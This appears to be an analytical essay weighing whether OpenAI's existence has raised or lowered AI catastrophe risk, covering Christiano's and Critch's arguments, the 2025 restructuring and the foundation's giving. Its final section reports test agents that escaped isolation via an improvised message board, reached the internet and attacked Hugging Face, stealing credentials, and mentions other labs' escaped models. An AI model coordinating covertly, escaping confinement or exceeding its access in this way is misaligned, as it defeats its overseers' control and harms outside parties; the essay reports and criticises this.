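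He believed that people on LessWrong significantly overestimated the harm OpenAI had done so far by shortening timelines, and he suspected that this harm was not the largest part of its overall effect. He said the same of the complaint that OpenAI had ended a period in which only DeepMind was working on AGI, an arrangement he considered "relatively flimsy." He left open whether OpenAI's other effects were good or bad.

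Christiano also described two arguments for acceleration that he had often heard at OpenAI. One was that alignment researchers had achieved so little in ten years that another month would hardly help them. According to this argument, most of their progress would come from interest and investment, which would grow as AI improved. He thought this was mainly wrong because the community of people working on safety had been growing independently of improvements in AI.

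The other argument was hardware overhang. In hindsight he thought the effect was real, and he guessed that it had done more good than all the extra direct work safety researchers would have accomplished if AI had progressed more slowly five years earlier. Yet he concluded that both arguments had been wrong even before GPT-3, when they were more plausible, and that people at OpenAI had probably believed them partly because it suited them.

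A reader found this contradictory and asked how the argument could be wrong if the benefit from the overhang was larger than the cost to alignment research. Christiano replied that he had compared one benefit with one cost, and that other costs were larger still. Slower progress would also have given the safety community more time to grow, so many more people would have been ready when the work became urgent.

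Made-up numbers can illustrate how his views fit together. Suppose that by speeding up AI, OpenAI lowered the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points by reducing the overhang, but raised it by 1 point through lost alignment research and 3 points by giving the safety community less time to grow. The benefit from reducing the overhang outweighs the harm from lost research, but acceleration still raises the risk by 2 points overall. A critic who claimed a 10-point increase would be overstating it fivefold, and a defender who counted only the overhang would wrongly conclude that acceleration lowered the risk.

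One of Christiano's readers asked how anyone could say that deep learning was progressing mostly outside OpenAI when so much of the progress was happening inside it. The same reader asked why people who cared so much about who built AI would publish research that helped anybody build it. Christiano had been describing other people's beliefs, but the second question does expose a weakness in them, because a lab that speeds up the field so that careful people will lead it defeats its purpose if it publishes its methods.

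He did not defend what OpenAI was doing by then. He wrote that if the company wanted to make the long-term future go well, it should not be disclosing or deploying better systems and probably should not be developing them. He thought the only question left to debate was "exactly how bad it is." OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. His judgment that critics exaggerated the harm covered only the period before that release, but he later estimated that it had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, which suggests that he did not change his mind much.

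### What a lost year costs

In the comment, Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by a year lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. He did not multiply this by any estimate of how far OpenAI had brought AGI forward, and he would probably reject the longer estimates. The table shows the rough results of that multiplication, using one full point per year as his upper limit and two larger reductions for comparison.

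| How much sooner AGI arrives | Survival lost at 1 point per year | At 3 points per year | At 5 points per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Six months | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Three years | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Seven years | 7 | 21 | 35 |

At Christiano's rate, reaching AGI six months sooner lowers the chance of survival by at most half a percentage point. That is an enormous harm when everyone alive is at risk, but OpenAI's other effects could plausibly outweigh it. If OpenAI raised the chance of survival by 2 points, through its alignment research or by weakening a Google monopoly, then founding it was a net benefit as long as it brought AGI forward by less than two years. If each year of acceleration lowers the chance by 3 points, the limit is eight months, and at 5 points it is about five months.

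People can therefore agree about what OpenAI has achieved and still disagree about whether it should have been founded. The founding is easy to defend if it led to a six-month advance at Christiano's rate, but if the advance was seven years at 5 points a year, OpenAI would need to have done more good than almost anyone claims.

The harm from each lost year is harder to estimate, and it probably varies from year to year. An extra year in 2017 would have gone to a few dozen alignment researchers with weak models, while an extra year just before AGI would go to a much larger field that could study systems close to AGI. OpenAI's founders and early staff mostly used up years like 2017, which favors Christiano's low figure. But if those years would have gone into building up the field, as he also believed, they were worth more than the research that would have been completed in them.

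The answer also depends on whose lives count. Christiano noted that about 1% of people die every year. Someone concerned only with people now alive might accept a 1% lower chance of human survival to have AGI a year sooner, if a safe AGI would prevent most of those deaths. A reader protested that a year of deaths and a 1% risk of extinction were not remotely equivalent. Both amount to about 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, but extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which matters greatly to most people in the AI-risk community.

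This comparison leaves out one way that acceleration harms even people now alive. The commenter who estimated three to seven years also counted the extra years of life that everyone would have had without the acceleration. If AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, bringing it forward by three years takes an expected year and a half from each person who would otherwise have lived through those years, even if the delay would not have made AGI safer.

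## The argument that OpenAI was better than the company that would have replaced it

If somebody was going to build systems like ChatGPT anyway, it mattered who did. Karnofsky relied on this point on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He guessed that without OpenAI, another company would be doing similar work, and said OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than that company would be.

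This defense sets a lower bar than the others because OpenAI only has to be less dangerous than the company that would have replaced it, not safe. But the comparison can't be checked directly, since that company never existed, and Karnofsky did not say what sort of company he had in mind. OpenAI looks careful compared with Facebook, whose longtime chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, publicly dismissed the danger of extinction, but it has no such obvious advantage over DeepMind, which had its own alignment researchers.

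The argument also depends on when the other company would have appeared. Any extra care OpenAI took is a clear gain if that company would have appeared at the same time, but if it would have appeared years later, that care also has to make up for the lost years.

### Critch's defense

Andrew Critch published a fuller defense of OpenAI on May 24, 2023. He had worked at MIRI and had been the first full-time employee of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. That spring he had also signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments, so he was not defending OpenAI because he wanted faster progress.

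In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Critch called himself, on balance, "a fan of OpenAI," mainly because its useful but fallible products had started a public debate. He also valued its public testimony, especially to Congress, where Altman had appeared eight days earlier. Critch thought OpenAI had helped people come to grips with the risk of extinction, more than if it had said and released less, or had never existed.

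Few people in the AI-risk community have defended OpenAI's existence outright, as he does with that last comparison. One reader, who had worried about being the only person on the forum with that opinion, thanked him.

Critch also liked OpenAI's charter. In it, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. He thought the charter put OpenAI under "tremendous pressure" from its staff and the public. Few companies promise to help a competitor win, and employees can quote a written promise to their managers. He also found that OpenAI had behaved as he expected from its announcements, though he sympathized with people who had expected it to give either more access to its models or less.

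He thought critics attacked OpenAI more than other laboratories because its products and statements gave them more to attack. He compared this to shooting the messenger. If the most forthright company suffers most for it, other companies will learn to say less, and the public will know less about the danger.

Critch believed that hostility had already damaged the debate with LeCun. He had once found LeCun's views thoughtful. He wrote that many safety advocates were incredibly rude to LeCun between roughly 2015 and 2020, and he partly blamed them for the poorer quality of LeCun's later arguments. A reader replied that this gave LeCun far too much credit, since rudeness does not excuse repeating bad arguments after others have pointed out their flaws. The example is weak support for Critch in any case, because he feared that laboratories would go quiet, and LeCun kept talking.

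OpenAI still talks publicly about the danger. Christiano noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had predicted it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months. He also cited a public essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the risks of AI that rapidly improves itself. OpenAI has been less candid about its own conduct. When Critch praised its openness, the company was still using nondisparagement agreements that discouraged former employees from criticizing it.

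### Why a pessimist defended OpenAI

Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at around 20%, and at less than 10% unless governments made a major international effort to control how people use AI. By his figures, more than half of humanity's chance of survival depended on regulation that he considered unlikely. A company that got voters and legislators talking about AI was supporting the effort most likely to save humanity, even if its own models were unsafe.

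He also worried less than Yudkowsky did about a single AI escaping control. He put the chance of extinction from that at 15% to 25%, and the chance of a slower disaster, in which every AGI obeys its owner, at about 50%. In that scenario, people gradually lose control of an economy run by competing AI systems and die from some combination of pollution, exhausted resources and war.

Someone who expects that disaster has reason to care less about whether one laboratory aligns its own AI and more about public debate and law. But they also have reason to regret OpenAI's founding, because it added a competitor, and the competition produced more competitors. Critch did not weigh this effect against the benefits he listed.

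A reader asked Critch how he could feel good about democratic processes that he expected to end in extinction. Critch agreed that the alternatives were even worse. He likewise approved of OpenAI in comparison with the alternatives to it.

### Whether OpenAI deserves credit for the warning

The commenter who thought OpenAI had brought ChatGPT forward by three to seven years gave it no credit for releasing its models. The commenter thought the vast majority of companies with such an impressive and useful new technology would have sold it too. Google is a partial counterexample, since it had kept its own chatbots off the market. So OpenAI deserves more credit for the release if the company that would have replaced it was a rich one protecting an existing business than if it was a startup that needed customers.

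The commenter also said that praising OpenAI for the warning was the reverse of shooting the messenger, to use Critch's phrase, because OpenAI had helped create the danger. This is a good objection to counting the warning as a benefit of OpenAI's founding. But it doesn't answer Critch's advice to critics, because a company that helped create a danger can still stop talking about it if candor brings only trouble.

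Critch was much harder on Microsoft, which he accused of deploying AI recklessly. He wanted regulators to ban it from training large models, and hoped that more responsible investors would "buy back" OpenAI from it. One reader thought these views overlooked that Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had made it a partner. The reader considered the result fairly predictable, but allowed that Critch might reasonably have predicted something else. Even so, a defense of OpenAI has to account for its choice of partner, particularly since Critch considered Microsoft's earlier support for OpenAI a good thing.

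In the discussion of *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, another reader asked whether Critch's reasoning made Microsoft even more praiseworthy, because its Bing chatbot had misbehaved more visibly than ChatGPT, making the danger more obvious. A supporter of Critch's view replied that Bing looked rushed and botched. The supporter suggested, without having asked any members of the public, that people learn more from a company that seems to be trying hard to make its product safe and still fails.

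The answer is plausible, but if visible failures are valuable because they warn people, a company can earn credit for almost any failure short of a catastrophe. The defense needs a limit on how much harm a useful warning may do, and Critch did not offer one.

### A better company than most

The commenter who gave OpenAI no credit for its releases still put it at about the 90th percentile of the AGI companies that might have existed in its place. The commenter approved of the charter, the partly nonprofit structure, the decision to withhold GPT-4's technical details and the publication of OpenAI's plans for superintelligence. The promise to help a rival left OpenAI a lot of room to decide who counted as safe and well-meaning, but it was better than no promise. Even so, the commenter judged OpenAI harmful because it had used up so much time.

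Karnofsky's comparison can therefore be correct even if OpenAI is not net positive. Whether it is net positive depends on how much safer it was than the alternatives, which a high rank does not show.

If the possible companies' effects on the risk of catastrophe follow a bell curve, a company at the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations better than the median. If OpenAI is such a company and the standard deviation is one percentage point, having OpenAI instead of a median company lowers the risk by about 1.3 points. If AGI came three to seven years sooner, and each lost year added one point of risk, Christiano's upper limit, the harm would be 3 to 7 points. For the benefit to outweigh that harm, the standard deviation would have to be at least 2.3 points for three lost years and 5.5 points for seven.

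These figures are only an illustration, but they help explain why, as Christiano had found, many people at OpenAI thought that who built AGI mattered far more than when. Someone who thinks companies differ enormously in how dangerous they are can accept the commenter's ranking and the lost years and still approve of OpenAI.

The commenter also compared OpenAI with a random pick from the companies that could have taken its place. The real substitute would probably have been worse than a random pick, because the company that takes the lead is likely to move fast and please investors. This favors OpenAI, although OpenAI has faced the same pressures since it took the lead.

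### What remained of the nonprofit

The nonprofit is the easiest difference to check between OpenAI and an ordinary company. OpenAI's for-profit arm originally limited what investors could earn and answered to the nonprofit's board. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to replace this arrangement. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the change, described the plan as a typical public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

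The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, would not accept that plan. OpenAI completed a different restructuring on October 28, 2025. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would remain in control and owned shares worth about $130 billion.

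The foundation owns 26% of the company, but its control comes from a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Microsoft owns 27% and kept access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, through 2032 (Fortune, 2025). Under the earlier terms, Microsoft's rights would have ended when OpenAI reached AGI.

OpenAI made 20 concessions to the attorneys general. One of the most important, in the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), requires the company's directors to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists others, including advance notice to the attorney general of significant changes in governance.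 The table compares some of the main conditions with the public record a year later, drawing mostly on two assessments by critics, Not For Private Gain (2026) and *OpenAI Report Card*.

| What OpenAI agreed to | What outsiders knew by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | It still has this power, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
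| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the company's charter, but critics doubt that OpenAI always follows it |
| The foundation's safety committee can require precautions or stop a release | The committee has formally requested two delays |
| At least two directors serve only on the foundation's board | Kolter and Christiano do |
| The company gives the foundation the staff and resources it needs | Critics found no sign of staff assigned to oversight |
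| The company reports every year on its progress toward the mission | OpenAI had published no report by September |

How good this looks depends on the comparison. One lawyer who had fought the original plan thought the result was a lot better than letting OpenAI carry on as a business with a charity attached, but in some sense a catastrophe compared with an idealistic view of what the founders had meant to create in 2015. Karnofsky compared OpenAI with the company that would have replaced it, which, if it was an ordinary company, would have had none of these obligations.

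Much of the credit belongs to the attorneys general, since OpenAI had proposed to give up more than they allowed. But they could intervene because OpenAI's founders had chosen in 2015 to create a charity, whose assets the states have a duty to protect. A defender can trace this benefit directly to that choice, since it would have been missing if the founders had started an ordinary company.

### Whether the safety committee restrains the company

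Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control under the new arrangement "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors tried to overrule the business when they fired Altman in 2023, but his return within days supports Weissman's view.

Kolter, who chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, gave some evidence on the other side when he testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

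Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but pointed out that outsiders don't know when or why the committee stepped in. Holding back an important model for weeks over a serious danger would show that the committee can make decisions that cost OpenAI money, which few corporate safety committees would dare to do. Delaying a minor release by a few days would show much less. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything expensive.

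The committee's members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own, and they oversee a company that trains some of the most powerful models in the world. Taylor also testified at the trial, where he described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety." This is a strange description of a foundation whose most important power is to overrule the company on safety.

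Critics also question the directors' independence. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run banking and finance companies. Not For Private Gain noted that these two directors' companies are significant OpenAI customers. Such conflicts are common in business, but the defense of OpenAI depends on it being better than an ordinary company.

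A foundation can control a company and still be more independent of it than the OpenAI Foundation is. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes comparisons with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls pharmaceutical companies. Critics of OpenAI point out that the Danish foundation's board is fully independent.

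### The foundation's money

Some defenders may point to the foundation's wealth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the foundation's latest tax filing. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. That total was more than the Gates Foundation or Harvard University had.

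The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its year-end assets. Nearly all of this was a single $40.5 million round of grants to 208 community organizations, described in the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the amount was "embarrassingly small."

Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, then promised at least $1 billion over the following year, including early spending toward a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. On December 4, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report, said that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants in the previous eight months and had already paid several hundred million dollars. If all these grants count toward the promise, the foundation has met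 it early in grants approved, though not yet in money paid.

Critics think the promise, which amounts to 0.6% of the foundation's assets, was much too small. Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt. A charity that believes the world is about to change greatly also has little reason to save its money for later. Not For Private Gain found the foundation's slow pace of giving especially surprising because Altman expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

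*$1 billion is not enough* calls for giving away tens of billions of dollars a year, starting with established charities such as GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in poverty. One reader replied that giving away that much money well is extremely hard. The reader said that Open Philanthropy had spent years learning how and had only just reached $1 billion a year, and that billions in new money for AI safety would attract fraud and mediocre research. The author agreed that AI safety was a hard field to fund but thought $2 billion to $3 billion could go to well-studied global health and poverty programs almost at once.

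Both could be right, because they were discussing different kinds of giving. Cash for poor families would do a great deal of good but wouldn't lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, and most people in the AI-risk community judge OpenAI by its effect on that risk. Only part of the foundation's program is relevant to it, mainly the plans to fund independent testing of AI models, research on preventing safety problems and defenses against biological threats.

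Ordinary technology companies have also produced enormous charities. Microsoft's profits built the Gates Foundation, and Open Philanthropy's money came largely from Facebook, through its co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. OpenAI's substitute might have made somebody rich enough to fund AI safety too. But that person would have had to choose to give the money away, as Moskovitz did, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has to use its assets for its mission.

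The foundation's wealth also gives its directors a reason to want OpenAI to grow. Taylor presented this as an advantage in 2025, since a more successful company would give the foundation more to spend. But the same directors would have to order any slowdown, which could cost the foundation billions. The rule that they consider only the mission in safety decisions is meant to prevent this conflict, but they would still know what the shares are worth.

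### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's safety oversight failed badly in the summer of 2026. The company was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents began communicating through an improvised message board on May 12. About 1,200 of them eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Employees noticed the board that month but did not understand its significance.

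On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required." On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The agents found another way to communicate and got onto the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

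OpenAI carried on after each of several warnings, which is strong evidence that it is not reliably careful. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier incidents. Either answer weakens the nonprofit defense, because the committee either knew and did not prevent the attack or was not overseeing the decisions that mattered most.

The evidence that a substitute would have done better is weaker. Anthropic and Meta accidentally left models unconfined, and those models also got into other organizations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The whole industry was struggling to contain its agents, including Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI and put more emphasis on safety.

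Critch had praised OpenAI for doing what it said it would do. By that standard, its handling of its Preparedness Framework was disappointing. The framework sets out when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards, and OpenAI had said it would revise the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of ability. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level in hacking, but it had not made the revision. It promised new safeguards and slowed some of its training, then restarted its largest training run on August 28. To its credit, it also published a technical report on the break-in and later disclosed other incidents.

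The California attorney general's office announced that it was investigating the break-in, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. A finding against OpenAI would show only that it had broken the law in 2026. The investigators have no reason to ask whether Google or a startup would have been more careful, or whether anyone could have foreseen the danger when OpenAI had only a few employees.

The break-in bears on the founders' 2015 argument that a laboratory without shareholders could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. OpenAI could have done so with little sacrifice by pausing the tests in June. It had shareholders by then, so its failure to pause them does not refute the founders' theory, but it shows what can happen after a laboratory gives up the condition the theory depended on.
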